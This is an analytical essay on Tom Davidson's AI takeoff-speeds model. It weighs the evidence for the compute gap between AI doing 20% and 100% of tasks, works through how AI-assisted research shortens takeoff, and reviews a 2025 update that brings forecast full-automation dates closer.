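Davidson also extrapolated from revenue. Market estimates suggested that the value AI added was doubling about every two years, while training runs grew tenfold over the same period. If AI could already do 1% of tasks, which he thought generous, it would need a little over four doublings to reach 20%, and so just over four more orders of magnitude of training compute. That puts the 20% milestone above 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the gap below 7.5 orders of magnitude. The argument was weak because he didn't know how analysts had produced the market estimates, and because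 revenue depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do.

**Differences between kinds of task.** This evidence is the most relevant because the gap measures differences between tasks. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated how larger GPT models would score on a range of language benchmarks. The models pass 90% on the first benchmark about four orders of magnitude before they pass it on the last if scores rise in a straight line, and about five if scores follow an S-shaped curve.

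Davidson adjusted these figures to reach a final estimate of five orders of magnitude. One benchmark was almost the same as the task GPT models are trained on, and leaving it out reduced the spread to about four orders. He subtracted one more for the Chinchilla rule, which lets performance rise faster with computing power. Then he added two, because researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, whereas tasks in the economy aren't selected this way and many don't involve language. He was surely right to make this last adjustment upwards, but its size was a guess. The extrapolations had also left out the benchmark on which models did worst, so even the measured part of the estimate was probably too low.

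The subtraction for Chinchilla reveals a problem with the definition. Davidson measures the gap with the algorithms of 2020, so by that definition a better method should let developers cross the gap sooner without making it smaller. But his model treats an improvement in algorithms as the same multiplier at every scale, and some improvements help more in larger training runs. A reviewer makes this point in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, citing Droppo and Elibol's measurements of the older LSTM neural network and the transformer, which language models now use. By those measurements, progress that takes four orders of magnitude of extra compute with LSTMs takes only 3.4 with transformers. Shrinking the gap is a rough way to allow for this effect, which makes the gap depend partly on the methods developers use rather than being a fixed property of the tasks.

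Training methods could widen the spread. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, had 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. GPT-1 was similar in size, with 117 million parameters, but took 10¹⁹ FLOP. If some paid tasks require the trial-and-error training that AlphaStar received and others require only text prediction, their thresholds could be four orders of magnitude apart for that reason alone. The reviewer noted that this gap might add to the spread among language tasks, for a total of more than eight orders of magnitude, as long as people are paid for tasks at both extremes. Davidson thought eight plausible. However, he was comparing only two systems and hadn't checked whether the pattern held more widely.

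**Progress within one kind of task.** Davidson estimated that GPT-3 used about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2. His "extremely rough sense" was that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need two more improvements of that size, or five orders of magnitude, to do all of them. The Chinchilla adjustment reduces this to four. He acknowledged that people may be bad at judging differences between systems much less intelligent than themselves.

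The world's best Go player is about 2,800 points above an intermediate amateur on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. Each doubling of training compute added between 300 and 700 points for DeepMind's Go-playing system, so crossing the human range took between four and nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude more compute. The distance is half as large when measured from just below professional level, where people begin to earn money from the game.

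Davidson estimated about five orders of magnitude from the GPT models and Go together, although GPT had given him four and Go about one. He raised the figure because it is easier to cross the human range in one kind of task than in all of them. But that correction comes from the differences between tasks, so he was counting the same evidence twice. The reviewer thought this whole line of argument was a mistake, because AI had already passed the best people at some things without coming close to the worst at others. The width of the human range in Go is therefore a poor guide to the distance between Go and, say, running a company. The objection seems right, and Go should have had almost no weight.

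Comparisons with brains produce the smallest gaps. Human brains have three times the computing power of chimpanzee brains, and Davidson added another factor of three for better "software", for a total of about ten. Under the Chinchilla rule, an AI model ten times larger takes 100 times as much compute to train. When he instead counted the computing a brain does while its owner grows up, the increase was only tenfold. So if the step from chimpanzee to human is enough to cross the gap, the gap is one or two orders of magnitude.

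Starting from rats gives four to six. Davidson could just about imagine rats doing 20% of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it, but he found the chimpanzee comparison more plausible and settled on three. There is no good way to test how much paid work a suitably bred rat or chimpanzee could do, so both starting points are guesses.

The comparison among people looks more rigorous because it starts from data. Davidson read three studies of brain volume and IQ. The largest had 13,608 participants and found a correlation of 0.25, from which he calculated that a brain 10% larger adds about four IQ points. A meta-analysis implied between 4.5 and six points and a study of siblings implied 3.5. He settled on 4.5 and then extrapolated:

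1. Multiplying brain size by ten takes about 24 successive increases of 10%.
2. At 4.5 points each, these add about 110 IQ points.
3. That is enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155, which Davidson thought would cross the gap.
4. A tenfold larger AI model takes 100 times as much compute to train, so the gap is two orders.

With a narrower IQ range, from 70 to 125, the gap is one order of magnitude. It is also one order of magnitude if the original range is kept but training compute grows in proportion to brain size instead of its square. Making both changes gives half an order of magnitude. The reviewer saw no evidence for using the square among people, since those with larger brains don't get more experience to learn from.

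The problem is the extrapolation, which Davidson himself calls heroic. A 10% increase is about one standard deviation of human brain volume. The effect of one such increase is inferred from a correlation, and the calculation assumes that it stays the same for 24 increases in a row, far beyond the size of any human brain. Davidson also added a note that a newer meta-analysis had found a somewhat weaker relationship, which would widen the gap.

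Even perfect data on brains wouldn't show how uneven AI's abilities are. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that AI could already write coherent, correctly spelled essays, which some people can't. Because of this unevenness, Davidson raised his IQ-based estimate to between two and three orders of magnitude.

**Horizon length.** Davidson also estimated how much slow feedback increases training compute. If feedback takes one second on the easiest 20% of tasks and a year on the hardest, the hardest need about 30 million times as much training compute for a model of the same size, or 7.5 orders of magnitude more. He expected the real contrast to be smaller. Ten seconds against a month gives about five orders of magnitude, so he wrote down "more than five". This evidence is weak because the result depends almost entirely on the two durations he chose,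 and he gave it a weight of only 2.

Using AI for only part of a job is awkward. This delays the 20% milestone, which is a reason to expect a smaller gap. Davidson gave this argument a weight of 4, the same as he gave the differences between kinds of task, but he had no numerical estimate for it.

| Evidence | Gap in orders of magnitude | Davidson's weight (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
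| Limits of AI in 2022 | Lowers the upper limit to about 9 | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | More than 3, best guess 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Progress within one kind of task | More than 4, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Animal brains | Best guess 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Human brains | Best guess 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 | 2 |
| Part-automation | Smaller, by an unstated amount | 4 |

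### Why the estimate isn't five

Davidson's overall best guess was four, and he wouldn't have been surprised by one or eight. He based it partly on a weighted average of an adjusted version of these figures. The five rows in the table with their own estimates average 4.2, close to his guess, if human brains count as 2.5 and horizon length as five. Without the two rows on brains, the average is five. So the central estimate is a compromise between about five from machine learning and two or three from biology.

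Such a compromise may not make sense. Davidson treats the brain comparisons as low-end estimates, and the reviewer argued against averaging lower bounds. If one argument shows that a journey is at least two miles and another shows that it is at least five, the journey is at least five miles, not three and a half. By this reasoning, the brain comparisons don't justify going below the estimate from machine learning.

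Part-automation is a better reason to choose four over five. It applies however uneven AI's abilities are, and it is the only item in the table that could lower a well-founded estimate. But the reviewer doubted that a smaller gap was the right way to represent it. If firms need a year to reorganise work around each new system, that delay may hold back early automation, as a smaller gap would, but it may persist as AI improves. A model with a smaller gap and no delay would then show AI's contribution to its own development speeding up without limit, even though each round would have to wait for firms to reorganise.

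Davidson's evidence therefore fits a gap of about five orders of magnitude slightly better than four. At half an order of magnitude a year, the difference adds two years to takeoff. That is small compared with the uncertainty, since his range of one to eight orders of magnitude implies a takeoff of two to 16 years. The Astral Codex Ten essay calls the considerations behind the estimate "hand-wavy", and Davidson describes his conclusions from each item as "very tentative".

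### How the gap depends on the endpoint

Davidson estimated the gap at four orders of magnitude before taking into account how much compute full automation needs. His best guess falls to two to three orders of magnitude if full automation needs only 10³⁰ FLOP, and rises to five to six if it needs 10³⁸ or more.

The low figure follows from the upper limit. An endpoint of 10³⁰ FLOP is only 5.5 orders of magnitude above the largest training run of 2022, and the AI of that time was far from being able to do 20% of tasks. If it takes 10²⁷ FLOP to reach 20%, only three orders are left for the gap. Davidson would have moved the 20% milestone a little lower, but there isn't much room to.

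With an endpoint of 10³⁸, the limit hardly matters. The reason for a larger gap is that such a high requirement would suggest that the hardest tasks need compute-intensive training, such as training with very slow feedback, while training with less compute could still produce AI that does a good deal of valuable work. The evidence from horizon length, which Davidson otherwise mostly set aside, then becomes more convincing.

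So nobody can choose the gap and the endpoint independently. When Davidson ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs, a low endpoint could not go with a large gap, which reduced the median gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude. Similarly, someone who thinks that full automation is two orders of magnitude away, and that AI can't yet do a fifth of cognitive tasks, must accept a gap of less than two orders, however they interpret the evidence from benchmarks and brains.

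This limit holds only until AI reaches the 20% milestone. After that, AI has crossed part of the gap, so the remaining distance is smaller than the whole gap. Full automation could then be close even if the gap is wide.

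## How the size of the gap changes takeoff and the date of full automation

The eight-year estimate for a gap of four orders of magnitude leaves out AI's own help with research. AI that can do some research tasks helps produce better algorithms and chips, which let AI do more tasks. Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model to work out how much this shortens takeoff. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a version that anyone can run with different inputs.

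### How the feedback works

The simulation moves forward in small steps of time, and the same things happen in each step:

1. The model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. The automation curve turns that number into the share of tasks AI can do, both in AI research and in the wider economy.
3. AI takes over those tasks if there are enough chips to run it, and people move at once to the tasks that remain.
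4. People and AI together produce better algorithms, better chips, and more goods and services.
5. The richer economy spends more on chips, so the next step starts with a larger training run.

In this loop, more effective compute allows larger training runs, which let AI do new tasks, and allows more copies of AI to run on the tasks it can already do. Better software helps immediately on every existing chip, while better chip designs take longer to help because factories have to make the chips first.

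At the start, most of the acceleration comes from people spending more. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" when AI can do about 6% of tasks, and that the human effort going into software research then grows at 25% a year. As the *Takeoff speeds report* explains, AI's contribution to the growth of research effort is roughly

share of research tasks automated × growth rate of effective compute

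If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI contributes more to acceleration than people do once it can do a quarter of research tasks, or perhaps 35% if we allow for bottlenecks. AI reaches either threshold fairly early in takeoff.

### How much automation adds to research

When AI automates a share f of tasks, workers can move to the remaining tasks, and each of those gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human work as before. Output grows by at least the same factor, provided AI's work on the automated tasks does too. Automating half of all tasks therefore at least doubles output. The same reasoning applies to research.

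The maximum is what research would gain from unlimited AI labour. In a simplified version of Davidson's production function,

output = [f × a^ρ + (1 − f) × h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the amount of AI work on each automated task, h is the amount of human work on each of the others, and ρ sets how tightly the human tasks limit the total. Davidson's central value for ρ is −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds. Because ρ is negative, the first term shrinks towards zero as AI labour becomes unlimited. Putting h = 1/(1 − f) into what is left gives

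maximum boost = 1/(1 − f)^(1 − 1/ρ) = 1/(1 − f)³

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum boost | Maximum boost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

At 20% automation, AI can't double the amount of research, however many copies run. At 75%, it could multiply the amount by anywhere from 4 to 64.

Progress speeds up by less than these figures suggest, because researchers duplicate each other's work and discoveries get harder to make. Limited equipment also holds back the speedup. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI that could do every cognitive task, without additional equipment, would multiply world output by about six and progress in hardware research by about 100.

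Software might keep accelerating even without more chips if each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles software efficiency, because each doubling of efficiency would then come sooner than the last. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives this about a 65% chance once AI can do all the research, and expects the acceleration to last for two or three orders of magnitude. Davidson lowered the estimate from 85% to allow for two possible obstacles: experiments need computing power, and some past progress may have come from adapting algorithms to ever larger computers. Both adjustments were judgement calls, and the historical data behind the 85% figure is thin.

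### From eight years to three

Without AI's help, takeoff lasts 12 years in the full model instead of eight, because the model includes more delays and bottlenecks. With AI's help, takeoff lasts about five years at Davidson's central values, so automation makes it roughly 2.5 times faster.

A rough calculation shows how a number like that can arise. It assumes that tasks are evenly spaced between 20% and 100%, and that AI multiplies the speed of crossing the gap by the minimum boost, 1/(1 − f). If each half of the gap would take six years without AI's help, then with it, going from 20% to 60% takes 3.6 years and going from 60% to 100% takes 1.2. The total is 4.8 years, three-quarters of which is spent on the first half of the gap.

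Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs (a Monte Carlo simulation). The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and the middle 80% lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. These figures leave out runs in which AI doesn't reach full automation by 2100. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Gap divided by speed, no help from AI | 8 years |
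| Full model, no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model with AI's help, central values | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs | 3 years |

The median is shorter than the central case partly because the typical gap in the random runs was 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of four. Davidson discarded any combination in which AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks or more than 5% of research tasks, then redrew everything except the compute needed for full automation. This ruled out large gaps when that compute requirement was low.

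A temporary burst of spending would help developers cross a small gap quickly. Davidson thought they could raise the fraction of the world's AI chips used in their largest training runs about tenfold over three years before reaching a limit. He therefore expected growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and only 0.4 later.

If the gap is two orders of magnitude, developers can cross it in just under three years, even without AI's help, before the burst runs out. If it is four orders of magnitude, they cross the first two just as quickly but need nearly five more years for the other two. Halving the gap therefore shortens takeoff by almost two-thirds.

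If full automation is easier than Davidson thought, takeoff is faster, because there is less room for a large gap and because developers start crossing it while they can still increase their share of the world's chips. When he lowered the median requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff time fell to 1.7 years and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034.

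Davidson's own forecast keeps the model's median of three years but widens the range for the middle 80% to between 0.3 and 20 years. AI might cross the gap in a sudden jump, which the model rules out, or it might take longer because companies are slow to gather data, deploy new systems and move staff to other work.

### Why a faster takeoff can mean later full automation

In the Full Takeoff Model, full automation comes later if tasks are more tightly bunched, provided the compute needed for full automation stays the same. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* notes that this counterintuitive result keeps coming up and recommends pointing it out each time.

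An example with made-up numbers shows why. The largest training run today uses 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, and AI needs 10³⁶ to do every task. Effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks. From then on, AI helps with research, and growth doubles to one order of magnitude a year.

| Gap | AI can do 20% of tasks | AI can do 100% of tasks | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
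| 2 orders | Year 16 | Year 18 | 2 years |
| 4 orders | Year 12 | Year 16 | 4 years |
| 6 orders | Year 8 | Year 14 | 6 years |

If the gap is narrow, AI isn't much use until shortly before it can do everything, so people have to make most of the progress towards full automation at their own slower speed. With a wide gap, useful AI arrives early and speeds up progress for longer. In the Full Takeoff Model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three years.

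Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which Davidson extended, leaves out this early help, and Davidson's dates differ most from Cotra's when the gap is wide. For a requirement of 10³³ FLOP and a gap of three orders of magnitude, Davidson's model moves Cotra's date from 2043 to 2038. For 10³⁹ FLOP and a gap of six orders of magnitude, it moves the date from 2062 to 2050. Some of the change comes from Davidson's assumption that spending on training will rise faster.

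If the 20% milestone stays fixed instead, the trade-off disappears, and a narrower gap makes takeoff faster and full automation earlier. Suppose AI in the example can do 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP, in year 12, whatever the gap. It can then do all tasks by year 14 if the gap is two orders of magnitude, and by year 18 if the gap is six.

Which of these applies depends on what one already knows. In 2022, AI was still far from the 20% milestone and Davidson had an independent estimate of the endpoint, so it made sense to fix the endpoint and ask how much earlier useful AI would arrive. Once AI reaches 20%, the date of that milestone is fixed, so learning that the remaining tasks are harder than expected can only make the expected date of full automation later.

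Davidson's shortcut for drawing the automation curve distorts the model's results when the starting point is fixed, because it makes the easiest tasks easier when the hardest get harder. If the requirement for full automation rises from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and the 20% milestone stays at 10³², investors wake up about two and a half years sooner, although the requirements for useful AI haven't changed. Takeoff then lasts 8.6 years. If the early part of the curve stays where it was, investors wake up on the original date and takeoff lasts 11 years.

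The opposite problem arises if a clever trick turns AI that can do 20% of tasks, at 10³² FLOP, into AI that can do all of them with no more training. In the model, this also raises the requirement for the easiest tasks to 10³² FLOP, so investors recognize AI's potential three years later than in the central case, and full automation comes only a little over a year earlier. If the requirements for the easiest tasks are left unchanged, full automation comes 3.4 years earlier. Takeoff lasts less than a year in both cases.

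The link between the two parts of the curve is too rigid. Some link is reasonable, because if tasks are bunched above 20%, they may well be bunched below it too.

### Does the trade-off hold outside the model?

A more general objection is that the trade-off comes from changing one input while holding the others fixed, but in reality the inputs may change together. Whatever makes takeoff slow may also make AI less useful along the way.

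For instance, firms might find it very hard to fit AI into their work. That would widen the gap, but it would also make the tasks still done by people a tighter bottleneck. If customers will pay only for AI that is cheap to run, it might also stop developers from making up for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer. With a gap of seven orders of magnitude instead of four, ρ at −1.25 instead of −0.5, and no option of longer thinking, the model gives a slower takeoff and later full automation, even though the compute requirement for full automation is the same. At the new value of ρ, automating half of research can multiply research output by at most 3.5, compared with eight at the old value.

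The best reply is that the example changes three things at once. The wider gap still brings full automation forward, but the other two changes delay it by more. Useful AI that arrives earlier still has longer to speed up research, but that alone doesn't show that a world with a slow takeoff will probably reach full automation sooner. A forecaster would also have to argue that the causes of a wide gap don't weaken AI's contribution to research, and some of them clearly could.

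The same objection applies to Davidson's view that a very slow takeoff is unlikely unless full automation is extremely hard. He argues that AI worth tens of trillions of dollars a year would attract huge investment and speed up research, so training runs would grow too quickly for the last tasks to remain out of reach for decades. This argument is persuasive if computing power is the main obstacle. But the model leaves out the possibility that developers automate the easy tasks and then run short of good data. Investors could then lose interest, and takeoff could be slow even if full automation required only modest compute.

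The *reviewer questions* suggest testing the model by starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with the next ten years of AI progress. The test would be only partly independent because Davidson chose many of the inputs with those years in mind. The reviewer compares the exercise to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, aircraft or computers, but still considers it useful as a baseline for discussion.

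### If AI research comes first

Davidson gives AI research tasks slightly lower thresholds than tasks in the wider economy, so when AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it might already be able to do 40% of research tasks. By the formula above, that multiplies research by between 1.7 and 4.6 at the start of takeoff, instead of the 1.25 to 1.95 calculated by assuming a 20% share for both.

If AI's help arrives sooner while the requirements for automating the rest of the economy stay the same, takeoff is faster and full automation also comes earlier. A narrower gap does not have both effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an extreme version in which AI companies make years of progress within months, before the technology has had much effect on the economy. People outside those companies could then see little warning in economic statistics.

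Takeoff looks slower when measured in research tasks than in tasks across the economy. In Davidson's random runs, the median time for AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% is 4.3 years for research and 2.9 years for the economy. Research takes longer because AI reaches the 20% mark there earlier, when it is still doing little to speed up progress. For example, suppose AI can do 20% of research tasks in year 0, 20% of the economy's tasks in year 2, all research tasks in year 4 and all of the economy's tasks in year 5. Takeoff then lasts four years measured in research tasks and three measured in the economy's tasks.

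The reviewer finds several reasons to expect AI to learn to do AI research fairly early. Much of the work is programming, where a computer can often check the answer, and benchmarks make progress fairly easy to measure. AI companies also have strong reasons to automate their own work, and they need few robots to do it. But AI research also requires deep understanding and creativity, so some of it could be among the last work that AI learns to do. If research turned out to be harder to automate than ordinary work, AI would take over a lot of ordinary work before it could help much with its own development, and takeoff would be slower than in the model.

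Both could be true of different research tasks. AI might write nearly all the code long before it can judge which experiments are worth running. Research would then speed up early, but the tasks left to people would limit how much.

### The 2025 update

A 2025 update to the model's inputs moved the projected date of full automation much closer. The website's central settings had given a date of 2040, with effective compute initially growing only about 2.5-fold a year. By 2025 it was clear that physical training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. Together, these increased effective compute about 12-fold a year, slightly more than one order of magnitude. At that rate, it takes less than four years to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude, even if AI contributes nothing to research.

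The second change was to estimate the endpoint from what AI could already do instead of from brains. The update put the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and assumed they could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. It kept Davidson's spacing of two orders of magnitude between automating 1% and 20% of tasks, and four more between 20% and 100%. That puts full automation at about 2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude below Davidson's 10³⁶.

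Faster growth alone moves full automation from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower endpoint alone moves it to 2032. With both, it arrives in late 2028.

| Case | Research tasks AI could do in late 2024 | Gap from 1% to 100% | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 orders | End of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 orders | 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 orders | About 2035 |

The update reverses Davidson's trade-off. It fixes the start of the curve and adds the gap on top, so a wider gap now means later full automation. The conservative case is so late mainly because it assumes that growth slows sharply. Its endpoint of 10³⁵ FLOP is almost three orders of magnitude above the central one, but at 12-fold annual growth that difference would add only about two and a half years.

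The 2.5% figure is a guess based on tests of AI at research engineering and on interviews with researchers. An error in it would have a limited effect because the early part of the curve is short. Going from 1% to 10% takes roughly one and a half orders of magnitude, or about a year and a half at 12-fold annual growth. The bigger risk is that the gap itself is wrong, because the update carried over Davidson's six orders of magnitude along with the weaknesses in the evidence for them.

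In the central case, AI can automate at least 10% of research tasks by the end of 2025, at least 20% by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all by the end of 2028, so takeoff in AI research lasts about two years. These yearly figures leave out AI's early help with research, which is small until AI can do more than 80% of the tasks. After that, progress is five to ten times faster than ever before for a year or two.

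As of early December 2026, the aggressive case has clearly failed, since AI can't yet do all research tasks. Its forecast that AI would master the mathematics test FrontierMath by around the end of 2025 was closer, as models reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026). Models can therefore score almost perfectly on a hard test before full automation, which suggests that such tests leave out some of the hardest parts of research.

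The central case is much harder to check because there is no agreed measure of the share of research tasks AI can automate. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still described the data on this as limited. The assumption about training has held up better. In October 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reported that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or about fourfold a year.

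That growth can't continue indefinitely. By about 2030, sustaining it would require companies to each spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for a single generation of AI. If the gap is only one or two orders of magnitude wider than AI could cross by then, crossing it might take much longer, because growth would be slower during the last part.

In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress in 2025 ran at 58–66% of the scenario's speed. If it continued at 65%, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, though the graders expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it. This is barely compatible with full automation in 2028, and the comparison is rough because *AI 2027* is a different scenario with different milestones.

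According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the AI Futures Project has since estimated that getting from an "Automated Coder" to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take 1.5 years if companies go at full speed and governments don't regulate them. That is shorter than Davidson's median takeoff of three years, but the period also starts later, when AI has automated one of the largest parts of AI research.

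## Why the same gap can give different takeoffs

Tasks can be spread in different ways across the same gap of four orders of magnitude between the 20% and 100% milestones. AI might master most of them soon after the first milestone or just before the last. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calls the spread of tasks "hugely important and uncertain", but adds in a footnote that his results are "not sensitive to small variations" in how much compute each share of tasks requires.

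Both statements can be true. Moving one milestone slightly may have little effect, while moving most of the tasks from one end of the gap to the other may have a large one. A calculation simple enough to check by hand can test this. It is far cruder than the Full Takeoff Model and doesn't come from Davidson's work or any other published model.

### Takeoff time as an area

The calculation uses the minimum boost that automation gives to research, 1/(1 − f). Suppose that the automated share f is the same in research as in the wider economy, and that all progress in effective compute speeds up by exactly this factor. If people would gain v orders of magnitude a year without AI's help, then

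speed = v ÷ (1 − f)

With v at half an order a year, the next order of magnitude takes about 1.6 years when AI does 20% of tasks, one year when it does 50%, and 0.2 years when it does 90%. The time to cross any short stretch of the gap is

years = width of the stretch × (1 − f) ÷ v

On a graph of the automation curve, 1 − f is the height between the curve and the 100% line, so width times height is the area of a thin vertical strip above the curve. Adding up the strips from 20% to 100% gives

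years of takeoff = area above the automation curve ÷ v

In symbols, T = (1/v) ∫₀ᴳ (1 − f(x)) dx, where x is the number of orders of magnitude gained since the 20% milestone and G is the gap.

We can also cut the same area into horizontal strips, one for each task that AI can't yet do. Each strip's height is the task's weight and its length is the task's distance beyond the 20% milestone, so the area is the sum of weight times distance over the remaining tasks. Without AI's help, the length of takeoff depends only on the distance to the last task, but with it, the length depends on the average distance to the remaining tasks, which the gap doesn't measure.

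If the gap were four orders and all the remaining 80% of tasks lay at the far end, the area would be 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and takeoff would last 6.4 years. If nearly all of them lay just beyond the 20% milestone, takeoff would take almost no time. An even spread would give a takeoff of 3.2 years, halfway between these extremes.

Davidson is right that small variations make little difference. His curve puts the 50% milestone about 1.7 orders of magnitude after the 20% milestone, slightly later than an even spread would, which by this formula lengthens takeoff from 3.2 years to 3.4. Moving the 50% milestone half an order of magnitude in either direction from there changes the length of takeoff by only 0.4 years.

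### Three curves with a gap of four orders

Larger variations are another matter. Consider three economies, all with a gap of four orders of magnitude and a basic speed of half an order a year:

- **Even:** the automated share rises at a constant rate from 20% to 100%.
- **Early bunch:** it rises from 20% to 90% within the first order of magnitude, and the last 10% of tasks take the other three.
- **Late bunch:** it creeps from 20% to 30% over the first three orders, and all the other tasks follow within the last one.

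| | Even | Early bunch | Late bunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area above the curve | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Years from 20% to 100%, without AI's help | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Years from 20% to 100%, with AI's help | 3.2 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Years from 50% to 100%, without AI's help | 5.0 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Years from 50% to 100%, with AI's help | 1.25 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

With AI's help, takeoff lasts more than four times as long in the late bunch as in the early one, for the same gap. If tasks were spread evenly, the gap would have to vary from 1.5 to 6.5 orders of magnitude to produce the same range of takeoff lengths. That covers most of the range from one to eight that Davidson said wouldn't surprise him, so uncertainty about the shape of the curve could matter almost as much as uncertainty about its width.

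When the bunch comes early, AI goes from 20% to 90% of tasks in under 11 months. By then it is speeding up progress tenfold, and the remaining three orders of magnitude take less than four months, compared with six years without AI's help.

The late bunch has the longest takeoff and the most abrupt end. AI needs four and a half years to get from 20% to 30% of tasks, because it is too limited to help much with research. It then takes over the remaining 70% in just over eight months. Four years into this takeoff, AI would be doing about 29% of tasks and gaining roughly two percentage points a year. Extending that trend would put full automation more than 30 years away, but it would arrive in 14 months.

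So whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow depends on where one starts measuring. The late bunch gives the slowest of the three takeoffs when measured from 20%, but the fastest when measured from 50%. Two forecasters could agree about every task's threshold, and one could still call the takeoff fast while the other calls it slow.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses another measure of takeoff that shows abruptness better. He compares how long successive doublings of world output take. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls takeoff fast if a doubling takes at most a quarter as long as the one before, and slow if it takes at least half as long. Every doubling since 1913 has been slow by this standard.

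Suppose that output in the three economies grows only through automation, and only by the minimum factor of 1/(1 − f). Output then doubles each time the share of tasks left to people halves. In the even economy, the first doubling takes 2.4 years and the second takes 0.6, a ratio of four. The early bunch has the same ratio, but its doublings take about eight months and two months. In the late bunch, the first doubling takes five years and the second takes two months, a ratio of 29. All three takeoffs count as fast, but growth speeds up far more in the late bunch, even though its takeoff lasts the longest.

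The arguments about task difficulty don't settle which shape is right. The bunch comes late if AI is awkward to use until it can do nearly a whole job, and early if most jobs share the same basic tasks but a few of those tasks are exceptionally hard. Davidson's curve, which gets gradually steeper, is slightly closer to a late bunch, but his reasons for making it steeper are too weak to rule out either of the other shapes.

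### Weaker feedback and a limit on speed

The formula leaves out diminishing returns to research, the months each training run takes, and competition for a limited number of chips between experiments and copies of AI. All of these would slow progress, particularly towards the end, when the speed predicted by the formula rises without limit. But abundant AI labour could boost research by more than the minimum factor, which would make takeoff faster.

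The delays can be long in hardware research. Davidson expected spending on it to grow at about 17% a year once investors recognize AI's potential, compared with about 5% before. In his model, chip improvement depends on the total research done so far, so faster spending growth raises that total only gradually. He calculates that chips would take more than ten years to reach their new pace of improvement. Most of the acceleration in the three economies would therefore have to come from software, or from spending more on existing kinds of chip.

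Two changes to the formula show roughly how much this matters. In the first, AI speeds up only half of the basic progress, so the speed is 0.25 + 0.25/(1 − f) orders a year. In the second, AI speeds up all of it, but progress can never exceed five times its basic speed, or 2.5 orders a year.

| | Even | Early bunch | Late bunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Years from 20% to 100%** | | | |
| AI speeds up all progress | 3.2 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
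| AI speeds up half of it | 4.2 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Speed limit of five times | 3.4 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| **Years from 50% to 100%** | | | |
| AI speeds up all progress | 1.25 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| AI speeds up half of it | 1.89 | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| Speed limit of five times | 1.45 | 1.56 | 0.41 |

The three takeoffs from 20% to 100% stay in the same order. The result for the early bunch is the least certain, because it relies on AI crossing three orders of magnitude extremely fast. The speed limit nearly doubles the length of the early bunch's takeoff, and without any help from AI that takeoff would take as long as the others.

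The abrupt end of the late bunch is much more robust because it doesn't depend on feedback. Once AI can do half of all tasks, the rest are only 0.7 orders of magnitude away, and people could cover that distance in 1.4 years without AI's help. Feedback makes the end even more sudden.

### A flat stretch and a straight line

Other modellers draw the curve differently. Epoch AI's *GATE* uses three numbers: the share of tasks that AI can do at the start, the effective compute needed for full automation, and the gap. The automated share stays at its initial level until effective compute comes within the gap of full automation. It then rises in a straight line on the logarithmic scale:

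f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (orders of magnitude since the rise began ÷ gap)

Here f₀ is the initial share, which is 10% by default. Epoch AI chose 10% partly because it fits the share of world output spent on computing, and partly because economists had estimated a net change of about 10% in the tasks people did between 1987 and 2017.

By default, full automation needs 10^36.5 FLOP. This is close to Davidson's estimate, and both figures are derived from Cotra's comparisons with brains. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 11 orders of magnitude less. Users set the gap as a fraction of this distance, and the default of about 0.55 makes it about six orders. This gap starts at 10% automation, while Davidson's starts at 20%, so the part comparable to his is about 5.3 orders, somewhat wider than his four.

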